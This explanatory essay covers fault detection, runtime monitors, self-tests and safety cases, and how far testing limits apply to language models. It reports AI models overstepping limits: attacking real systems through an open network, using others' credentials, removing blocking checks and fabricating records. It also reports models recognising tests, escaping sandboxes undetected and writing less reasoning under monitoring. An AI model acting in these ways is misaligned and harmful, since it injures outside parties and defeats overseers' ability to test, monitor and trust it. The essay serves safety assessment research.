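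Eventual detection is of little use for safety. The pressure is certain to fall one day, but the primary channel may fail first. Bollig shows that in ordinary finite-state models, if an observer always recognises a fault eventually, it does so within some fixed delay. The delay can be unbounded only if the model also assumes that the warning cannot be postponed for ever. An engineer whose safety argument relies on such an assumption should replace it with a deadline and show that the hardware meets that deadline.

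Bounded detection can also confirm the absence of a fault. If an observer can recognise every fault within two steps, then a record with no warning proves that the backup was working two steps ago. Bollig proves that the two abilities are equivalent when there is a single observer. Confirmation may be more useful to the car's owner, who can then learn something about the backup from a clean record.

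### Requirements that no finite record can settle

Even an observer who sees everything may be unable to judge some requirements. Bollig's monitors give one of three verdicts: true, false or undecided. For "the car never hits anyone", the verdict is false once there is a collision. Until then it stays undecided, unless a model of the system rules out any future collision. For "the car eventually reaches its destination", the verdict is true once the car arrives and undecided while it still might.

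No finite record can settle whether a car meets the requirement "the backup brake's self-test keeps running, again and again, for ever". A test that has run a thousand times may still stop tomorrow, and one that has not run for a year may still resume and continue for ever. A monitor for this requirement would therefore output "undecided" for as long as the car existed. The same is true of "from some point on, the two clocks always agree".

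A requirement is *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, some possible continuation would settle whether it is met. The monitor may still never reach a verdict. For example, the car might drive forever without arriving, though a verdict would remain possible at every moment.

The practical solution is to set a deadline. With the slightly different requirement that "the self-test runs at least once in every ten hours of operation", a timer can detect a violation as soon as ten hours pass without a self-test. This is one reason Yang and Wang put explicit time limits in their rules.

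### How well do perception monitors work?

Diagnosability assumes an exact model, and nobody has one for a neural network that processes street scenes. Engineers can still compare the outputs of several sensors and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) tested this in simulation on Baidu's Apollo. Apollo makes separate lists of obstacles from its camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), then fuses them into a fourth. For each of the six pairs of lists, the monitor checks whether the two agree on the number of obstacles, their positions (to within 2.5 metres) and their types, which makes 18 tests.

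A failed test shows that at least one of two lists is wrong, but not which one. The researchers tried several algorithms for identifying the faulty one, using ten scenarios that included a hidden pedestrian and an overturned truck. The best, a probabilistic model trained on 1,320 moments from the simulations, was 96.7% accurate on faults in the obstacle lists.

That figure overstates how well the algorithm detected faults. It found only 67% of them, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. The percentages imply that the 165 test moments contained 146 faults out of a possible 1,980, and that the algorithm found 98. Most possible faults were therefore absent, so a monitor that never reported anything would have been 92.6% accurate.

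Detecting that something was wrong was easier. A simple rule that raised the alarm whenever any test failed was right 89% of the time. The probabilistic model was right only 77% of the time, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. The simple rule was the better choice for a car that will brake no matter which sensor is at fault.

In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten more runs at different times of day and in different weather, the monitor gave an average warning of 7.54 seconds and raised no false alarms.

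But as the car got closer, the deer left the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar both missed it. All the lists that covered that patch of road now showed it as empty, so the alarm stopped. For those few metres, the record was the same as for a road with no deer. The car would have been safe only if it had braked at the first alarm and kept braking after the alarm stopped. Antonante and colleagues suggest improving the tests so that a monitor flags any obstacle that vanishes.

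They also calculated how many simultaneous faults the 18 tests could always identify correctly. If a test fails whenever anything it compares is faulty, the number is five. If a test may pass when everything it compares is faulty, as with the camera and lidar that both missed the deer, the number falls to three. The researchers' own deterministic algorithm makes a still weaker assumption about the tests, under which the number is zero.

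Yang and Wang's more recent experiment used one network and one rule, which required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary simulated scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed in 31 without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one case, glare made the network lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised the alarm because it had been tracking the pedestrian who disappeared.

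With only 31 cases, the true detection rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. In the two missed cases, the network had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule applied only to objects the network classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the network must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has a record of what each object really is. A car on the road has no such record, so it would need a second source of information, such as another sensor, to check the rule.

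The wider literature is less encouraging, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that it does not yet allow definite statements about how well these methods work, because studies use different evaluation methods and their results conflict. Several monitors that had done well in their inventors' papers did poorly in an earlier benchmark. Many monitors flag unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that networks make mistakes on them. But networks handle some unfamiliar images correctly and get some familiar ones wrong, so these monitors raise many false alarms and miss many errors.

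### Late alarms and false ones

A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system, including which hazards it removes, which remain and how much availability the system loses.

False alarms can easily outnumber real ones, because dangerous failures are rare. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector fails dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and a monitor catches 93.5% of these failures but raises a false alarm on 1% of drives. That false alarm rate is well below the 3.6% upper limit that Yang and Wang calculate from their 100 clean scenarios. Over 10,000 drives, the monitor will raise about one real alarm and 100 false ones.

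If every alarm triggers an emergency stop, some false alarms will cause crashes. Even if every failure the monitor catches would otherwise have caused a crash, the monitor does more harm than good if more than about one in 107 false stops causes an equally severe crash. Experiments with a hundred ordinary scenarios are far too small to show whether a monitor exceeds this threshold. A gentler response, such as slowing down, makes false alarms less harmful but may not be enough when the alarm is real.

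### Monitors that fail, and responses that are not safe

A monitor is also hardware and software, and it can fail without any visible change, leaving the system with a latent fault in its backup. Suppose the driving software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and a working monitor catches 99% of these errors, so that one error per million hours gets through. If the monitor fails silently at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour and nobody checks it for 10,000 hours, it will be out of operation for about 5% of that time on average, and the rate of uncaught errors will be about six times as high.

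A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the system it monitors. If the Patriot's monitor had used the same conversion from ticks to seconds for its reference clock, both times would have drifted together and always agreed. A shared power supply, camera or training set can also make both fail together. Engineers try to keep monitors simple and separate, but a separate monitor with its own sensors costs more, and its disagreements with the main system cause more false alarms.

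When a monitor detects a problem, the system also needs something safe to do. Ferreira and colleagues point out that it is often hard to design a simple car controller that does not itself rely on machine learning to work out what is around the car. The usual alternatives are to hand control to a human, which is dangerous when there are only seconds to react, or to brake hard, which may be dangerous on a motorway.

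The protective response was the hazard in Ariane 5's inertial units and the Boeing 787's generator control units. Shutting down one unit is reasonable when another can take over, but it fails when the same fault affects all of them.

### Probes and self-tests

Engineers can detect a dead backup brake in two ways. They can add a probe, such as the pressure sensor, to observe more during ordinary runs, or they can add a periodic self-test, which is a new kind of run. For example, while the car is parked, the test can apply the backup channel alone and measure whether the brake pads press on the discs. A dead backup then gives a different result from a working one, so the fault becomes diagnosable, with a maximum delay of the interval between tests plus the length of one test.

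It may seem that a probe that takes readings every second must be better than a test every ten hours, but the probe can fail as well. Suppose each brake channel fails at $10^{-5}$ per hour, as before, and the sensor sticks at "normal" at a rate of $\lambda_s = 10^{-6}$ per hour. If the sensor sticks first and the backup dies afterwards, nobody will notice. With $\lambda$ for the failure rate of a brake channel and $T$ for the hours that pass without anyone checking the sensor, the average rate at which the primary then fails too is about

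$$\lambda\times\frac{\lambda\lambda_s T^2}{6}.$$

Over 10,000 hours this comes to $1.7\times10^{-9}$ per hour. That is about 300 times lower than the rate for a backup with no probe and no tests, but over three times the $5\times10^{-10}$ for a perfect self-test every ten hours. Using both the probe and the self-test lowers the rate further, especially if the self-test also checks the sensor, for instance by releasing the pressure on purpose and confirming that the reading falls. Engineers can test a monitor in the same way, by feeding it a false signal that breaks its rule and checking that the alarm goes off.

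Self-tests wear out parts, and while a test has the primary channel disconnected, the car has no redundancy, so engineers usually want to run it when the car is standing still. But a parked car's brakes are cold and under light load, so a channel that fails only when hot will pass. The gap between what fails in a test and what fails in operation can be large. Nearly all of Google's defective servers, for example, passed the tests of single instructions.

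When a device tests itself also matters. Many devices do so at start-up, when nobody is using them yet. A start-up test of the Patriot's computer would have found a clock error of zero every time, because restarting reset the clock. To find a fault that grows with uptime, a device has to run the test just before the next restart.

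## How far does the limit apply to neural networks and language models?

The weights of a trained neural network are numbers that stay the same until somebody changes them, whereas brakes wear out and clocks drift. To run the network, a computer does arithmetic with these numbers and the input. A language model repeats this for every token, picking each one partly at random. A tester can count everything that enters the calculation as input: the instructions, the conversation so far, the replies from any tools the model uses, and the seed of the random number generator. The same input then always produces the same output on sound hardware.

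Under this definition, every harmful output the model can produce has an input that triggers it. If a tester has seen no harm, any harmful inputs are among those not yet tried. This makes the model like the oximeter, whose fault a larger sample would have exposed, and unlike the car with the dead backup brake. Testers can't try every input, but they can search for harmful ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents, which are AI systems that change a task or its surroundings, observe how another model responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

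People use a model as part of a service, which runs the weights on particular machines, connects the model to other systems and replaces the weights from time to time. Changing the prompts does not change any of these conditions, so the strict limit applies to the service even where it does not apply to the weights.

### Bugs in the serving software

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its model Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although nothing was wrong with the model itself. From 5 August, one of the bugs sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread traffic over the servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

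In early August, a tester sending independent requests through the public service would have needed about 370 of them for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server. Someone running the same prompts on a correctly configured test server would never have reached one.

Even a tester who reached the wrong servers might not have noticed. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a 1,000-question test correctly. Chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server and the model gets all of those wrong, its score falls by only 0.64 points. With 16% misrouted, it would fall by nearly 13. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that these failed to detect the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Researchers measured the same kind of masking in Java programs.

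Another bug was in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code for Google's TPU chips. To save time, the serving software used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). Batch size can depend on what other customers are doing, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug was also a Heisenbug, which came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on.

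In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a different problem. It happened to hide the compiler bug as well, so no prompt could have shown the bug while the workaround was in place. They removed the workaround in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

Anthropic responded by planning to run its quality tests continuously on the production systems, which would sample the servers' condition as well as the prompts. The tests could also catch some of the defective chips described earlier, if those chips corrupt answers often enough to affect a score.

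### Tests wrongly connected to the internet

Whether an action does harm can depend on where the model carries it out. Uploading a malicious program as part of an exercise becomes an attack if the network isn't sealed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open.

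In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a real security company's database.

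The open connection was a fault in the test environment, and tests in a properly sealed environment could not have revealed it. An engineer could have found it in seconds by trying to reach an outside address.

The model's conduct was a separate problem, and inputs did trigger it. Anthropic had never run a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope, so its checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. In a simulated replica built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, two runs have a 96% chance of showing the problem at least once. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30% of the time.

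The records were also hard to search. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but it missed some transcripts with internet access, including those from the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Models that change after testing

A test result applies to the version tested. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please its users. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, a 2026 position paper, mentions the case as evidence that such problems reach the public. Testing the earlier version, however many times, could not have revealed behaviour that the update introduced.

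Outsiders may not know that a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documentation and ordinary access were generally not enough to verify that the model served was the one that had been evaluated. It proposes rules for when providers must disclose a change in behaviour, and legal protection for independent testers. Cryptographic proofs of which model produced a reply, such as those from FlashProve, could eventually let outsiders verify that the served model is the evaluated one.

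### Aims that have not yet shown

A model might also learn an aim during training that would lead it to do harm in some situation that has not yet arisen. If the weights stay fixed, some input would reveal the aim, but the tester may be unable to produce it. For example, the model might act on the aim only when the input includes a digital signature that the tester cannot forge. This tester would get the same record from a model without the aim, so the strict limit applies. Further training could also cause an aim that previously affected no output to start affecting outputs.

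*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) bases its argument on this kind of property. It cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to uncover it, without telling them how the model had been trained. Teams with interpretability tools, which help people work out what a network's internal values represent, did materially better than a team without access to the data.

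The experiment shows that access can help, but the comparison involves data as well as tools, so it does not show how much the tools alone contributed. The organisers had also planted the objective, so there was something to find. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model cannot tell whether the model has no hidden objective or the search missed it.

### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test from a few signals, such as the position of the steering wheel. Language models can use any clue in the text to recognise a test, and they have become good at it. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models before release and reports its recent results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news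 report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. A figure from Anthropic's own audits comes closer to measuring the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an AI investigator used interpretability tools to read Mythos 5.2's internal states, and a second AI scored the results. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. As cheema objects, Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

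Suppose a model fails at rate $F_s$ when it treats the situation as a test and at rate $F_n$ when it does not. If it treats a share $s$ of the test runs as tests, the tester measures

$$sF_s + (1-s)F_n.$$

In real use the model will seldom suspect a test, so its failure rate will be close to $F_n$. If $s$ is 0.96, 3,000 clean runs contain only about 120 in which the model did not suspect a test. By the $3/n$ rule, the upper limit on $F_n$ is 2.5%, compared with 0.1% if suspicion made no difference. If the model suspected a test every time, the runs would put no limit on $F_n$. This calculation is pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave exactly as it otherwise would.

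In an OpenAI study, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the obvious worry, that models behave better when they suspect a test. The models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

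The result seems to depend on what the model's reasoning identifies as the purpose of the test. The model succeeded 61.3% of the time when its reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it identified the purpose as resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. The matching between tests and real sessions was approximate, and six models are a small sample. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rate.

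A tester cannot correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested by adding a fixed safety margin, because the error may change direction from one test to the next. More realistic tests help for a while. OpenAI has models continue real conversations, with identifying details removed, while another model simulates the replies from tools. Inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal the simulation, and a setting that one generation of models accepts as real may look artificial to the next.

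The evidence from Mythos 5 is against dismissing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model wrote that everything was simulated. In a UK AISI incident in July 2026, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently attacked even where, if asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. Anthropic reran parts of its own incident with stronger evidence that the network was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

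### What written reasoning can show

Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they act or answer. A monitor that reads this reasoning has more information than one that sees only the actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

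One such property is a model's need to write down its working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing anything down, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models could only do this with problems that would take the student about six minutes. When a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor has less to read.

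UK AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor had access only to their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

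A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic's new reasoning-based monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when they were run on it, because the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation led them to conclude that nobody was at risk. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught this behaviour reliably.

Models may also write less reasoning when told they are being monitored. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them about a monitor. In UK AISI's testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning, and Google DeepMind has acknowledged that this model is harder to monitor than earlier versions.

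### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Someone with access to a model's internal values does not have to rely on what it writes. They can use those values, for example, to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in any sample they could practically collect.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in three small models with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from precisely defined distributions, such as strings of English words, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next token. To find the true frequencies, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model for each distribution. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

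Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. They used the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the target token's score, to find inputs that made that token more likely. They then reweighted the results to correct for having chosen the inputs this way.

The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal values, so they didn't need to find an input that produced the target. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then calculated how often the gap would close. The more complex one split the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent.

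Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually high, and each is high in one run out of 1,000. If the parts are independent, the true probability is one in a million, so 10,000 runs will probably include no example, but they will include about ten high values of each part. Pairing every value of one part with every value of the other gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100, or one in a million, produce the target. With 65,536 runs, pairing gives about 4.3 billion combinations.

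If the two parts tend to be high together, the estimate will be too low. This can happen even when they are uncorrelated on average, because they can still reach their extremes at the same time.

Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did better than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an example of the behaviour, which may be very hard. Yang and colleagues, whose work is described above, later took importance sampling much further, but their method also has to find an example.

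### Calculating an average from the weights

A more recent method runs no samples through the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies it to multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes each sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

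For a single ReLU whose input follows a standard bell curve, the average output has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399.$$

Estimating this by sampling would take about 340,000 draws for a typical error of 0.001, while the formula gives the answer at once. Networks with several layers usually have no practical exact formula, because the values leaving a ReLU no longer follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore describe each layer's values with cumulants. The simplest are the averages, then the variances and covariances, which measure how much values spread and move together. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, ignores those above a chosen order, and outputs the average for the last layer.

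For a network with $n$ units per layer and a target error of $\varepsilon$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ when the target error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

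These networks had random weights, as a network does before training. Training creates relationships between units that the low-order cumulants may not capture, and the method works less well on networks with more layers. It also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated environments as suitable uses, but nobody can write down a distribution for what people will ask a chatbot.

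If the method becomes practical for large trained models, it will account for inputs that no tester would ever draw. But it will still analyze only the stored weights, so Anthropic's routing bug would not have changed its result.

### How many samples an imperfect probe needs

A probe is a small program, usually trained on labelled examples, that reads a network's internal values and classifies its state. It might classify a model's answer as honest or deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

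Srivastava calculated how many samples such a probe needs to estimate the risk from a hidden state that makes a model unsafe. Let $\alpha_1$ be the chance that the probe recognises the state when it is present, and $\alpha_0$ the chance that it correctly reports its absence. The quality of the probe is

$$\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1,$$

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. To estimate the average loss in real use to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability of at most $\eta$ of missing by more, it is enough to have

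$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples. With $\alpha_1 = 0.95$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.99$, $\gamma$ is 0.94. An estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence then takes about 1.1 million samples. If the probe is right only 75% of the time in either state, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the number rises to 3.9 million.

The reason $\gamma$ matters is that the tester has to correct for the probe's mistakes. If the hidden state is present in a share $p$ of cases, the probe flags a share

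$$q = p\alpha_1 + (1-p)(1-\alpha_0), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-(1-\alpha_0)}{\gamma}.$$

When the true share is 2%, the better probe flags 2.88% of cases, and the correction recovers the 2%. Dividing by $\gamma$ also magnifies the random error in $q$, so a weak probe needs many more samples.

The formula is less reassuring than it looks. Srivastava assumes this tester can draw inputs from real use, which a tester often cannot do before release. By Hoeffding's inequality, a tester who could also see the loss on each input would need only about 18,000 inputs, so the probe is mainly useful when the harm would not show in the output.

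Testers also cannot know $\gamma$ without examples of the state that the probe should detect. Researchers can train models to deceive and measure how well a probe recognises the deception, but a deceptive aim that arose on its own might look different inside the network. If the probe flagged such an aim no more often than it flags honest answers, $\gamma$ would be zero and no number of samples would be enough, but the tester would still be using 0.94 in the formula.

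### Should regulators require a look inside?

Researchers disagree about how much weight regulators should give to each kind of evidence. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want AI regulation to be modeled on aviation certification. They propose statistical tools that put an upper bound on a system's true failure rate without access to its internals. As with the $3/n$ rule, this bound can be valid for the inputs and conditions the tester sampled. Regulators would need separate evidence that these match real use, and aviation certification also requires calculations about hidden failures that tests would not reveal.

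Seth and Sankarapu think that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or robustness. They object to using such tests to show that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. A model may conceal a hidden objective, so good test results cannot bound the probability that one exists. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and found that these increasingly call for evidence for claims of this kind. They judge that the evidence for SB-53, California's law on catastrophic AI risks, would require access that independent testers do not currently have.

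They propose that laws limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry, and that developers expand the access they already give outside testers. Testers could then use probes, compare a model's internals before and after training, and copy internal values from one run into another to see what changes. They acknowledge that these methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the limits of behavioural evidence.

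*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous paper, accepts that such evidence is useful but opposes making it the decisive condition for deployment. It argues that society licenses surgeons without a theory of how each surgeon's brain reaches a decision, relying instead on exams, supervision, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. The paper likewise proposes approving an AI system only for a particular use, and only if outsiders can check it, someone monitors it, a named party is responsible, affected people can appeal, and there is a procedure for withdrawing it.

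It also cites evidence that knowing what is inside a model may not be enough to predict what it does. In one clinical study, the model's internal values identified hazards better than its answers did, by 53 percentage points. An inspector who found a hazard represented inside the model could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model would warn the patient.

The comparison with surgeons works best when failures are visible, limited in size and frequent enough to reveal a pattern. A hospital can suspend a surgeon after several bad outcomes. But an AI agent with a hidden aim might cause no bad outcomes until it causes an irreversible one, and millions of copies could share that aim. Monitoring and revocation may then come too late, which makes Seth and Sankarapu's argument stronger.

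But inspecting the weights before release would not have revealed Anthropic's misrouted requests, the open connection in its security tests or a later update to the model. The Open-Box Fallacy recommends the monitoring needed to detect these, but such monitoring is often missing even in medicine. The paper cites a review of documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 9.0% of the documents included a study that would follow the device's performance after it went on sale.

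## How can different kinds of evidence support one safety claim?

Regulators can use evidence from both testing a system and looking inside it by asking the developer for a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra write in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that most regulations for critical systems require a documented case of some kind.

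For the car, the main claim might be that it hits pedestrians less often than some stated rate in city traffic. The developer divides this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each:

- The driving software brakes for pedestrians. The evidence is three million simulated crossings without a failure, assuming that simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.
- Either brake channel can stop the car alone. The evidence is a track test with each channel disabled in turn, assuming that customers' cars have the same brakes as the test car.
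- A dead backup never goes unnoticed for more than ten hours. The evidence is the self-test and its records, assuming that the test detects every way the backup can die.
- The channels rarely fail together. The evidence is a fault tree, assuming that they share no parts.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives such assumptions their own place in the argument, because the assumptions are often the main source of remaining doubt. The paper also separates measurements from their interpretation. For example, "Three million crossings ended without a collision" is a measurement, while "The car hits someone in fewer than one crossing in a million" is an interpretation that depends on the assumptions.

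If the developer is 95% confident in each of the four claims and they are independent, the confidence that all four are true is $0.95^4$, or 81%. Adding the four 5% doubts instead gives a confidence of at least 80%, however the claims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these calculations but now do so only for certain kinds of argument. Both figures drop with every added claim, even when two claims support the same conclusion in different ways and ought to raise confidence.

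### Which method can find which fault?

| Method | Faults it can reach | Main assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input sampling | Faults that cause visible failures on a fair share of inputs | Test inputs and conditions match real use | Conditions that stay fixed during the tests |
| Search for failures | Faults that only rare inputs expose | The simulator is right about the failures it produces | How often failures occur, and conditions that stay fixed |
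| Fault injection | Poor responses to faults on the tester's list | Injected faults behave like real ones | Unlisted faults, and how often any fault occurs |
| Model analysis and proof | Any violation the model allows, including rare combinations and long running times | The real system matches the model | Whatever the model or specification omits |
| Runtime monitoring | Faults that change a monitored signal, in any condition | The monitor works and a safe response is available in time | Faults that leave those signals unchanged |
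| Self-tests | Latent faults in the parts that the test exercises | Parts behave in the test as they do in use | Faults that appear only under other loads or between tests |
| Inspection of a network's internals | Hidden states that the tools can recognise | Known examples resemble the real thing | Serving hardware, configuration and later updates |
| Service records | Failures in conditions that nobody listed | Future use resembles past use | Failures too rare to have happened yet |

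Model analysis can show that the design allows a dead backup brake, a self-test can find one in a particular car, and workshop records can show how many cars have one.

### What a clean record does to two suspected faults

Suppose that before testing, engineers estimate a 5% chance that the car has a fault that makes it fail one crossing in 1,000. They estimate another 5% chance that its backup brake doesn't work, which no crossing can reveal, and a 90% chance of neither. For simplicity, they ignore the possibility of both. They then run 4,606 independent crossings without a failure.

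They apply Bayes' theorem, multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a clean record in that case, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 100%. A car with the visible fault produces a clean record with probability $0.999^{4606}$, or about 1%, while the other two cars always produce one. The last column adds a self-test that detects 90% of dead backups and never flags a working one.

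| | Before testing | Chance of a clean record | After 4,606 clean runs | After also passing the self-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible fault | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| Dead backup | 5% | 100% | 5.3% | 0.55% |
| Neither | 90% | 100% | 94.7% | 99.4% |

The probability of a dead backup rises slightly because the visible fault has lost nearly all of its probability to the remaining possibilities. A sound car stays exactly 18 times as likely as one with a dead backup. Even an endless clean record would leave the probability of a dead backup at about 5.3%, while passing a single self-test cuts it to about a tenth of that. Repeating the self-test helps only if it doesn't miss the same defects every time.

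Engineers can check beforehand whether a test is worth running for a given claim. Bloomfield and Rushby use a measure named after the statistician I. J. Good,

$$\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \neg C)},$$

where $E$ is the evidence and $C$ is the claim. A clean record scores zero for telling a sound car from one with a dead backup, because both are equally likely to produce it.

### Measured failure rates or freedom from faults?

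The example gave a probability that the car has no fault at all, and engineers disagree about whether such figures belong in a safety case. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two extreme positions. On the statistical view, developers should measure how often software fails in realistic testing. On the "perfectionist" view, they should use reviews, systematic tests and proofs to argue that the software has no relevant faults.

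Both kinds of figure help to predict whether a program will get through $T$ uses without failing:

$$P_{\text{surv}}(T) = P_{\text{perf}} + (1-P_{\text{perf}})(1-\theta)^T.$$

Here $P_{\text{perf}}$ is the probability that the program has no faults, and $\theta$ is its probability of failing on each use if it does have faults.

Bertolino and Strigini consider an aircraft type whose 400 planes each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights in all. If the software fails on average once in ten million flights, there is a 30% chance of at least one failure over those flights. By the $3/n$ rule, engineers would need 30 million flights without a failure to show even this rate. But if they could justify a 90% probability that the software has no dangerous fault, the chance of a failure would be at most 10%, however long the planes flew.

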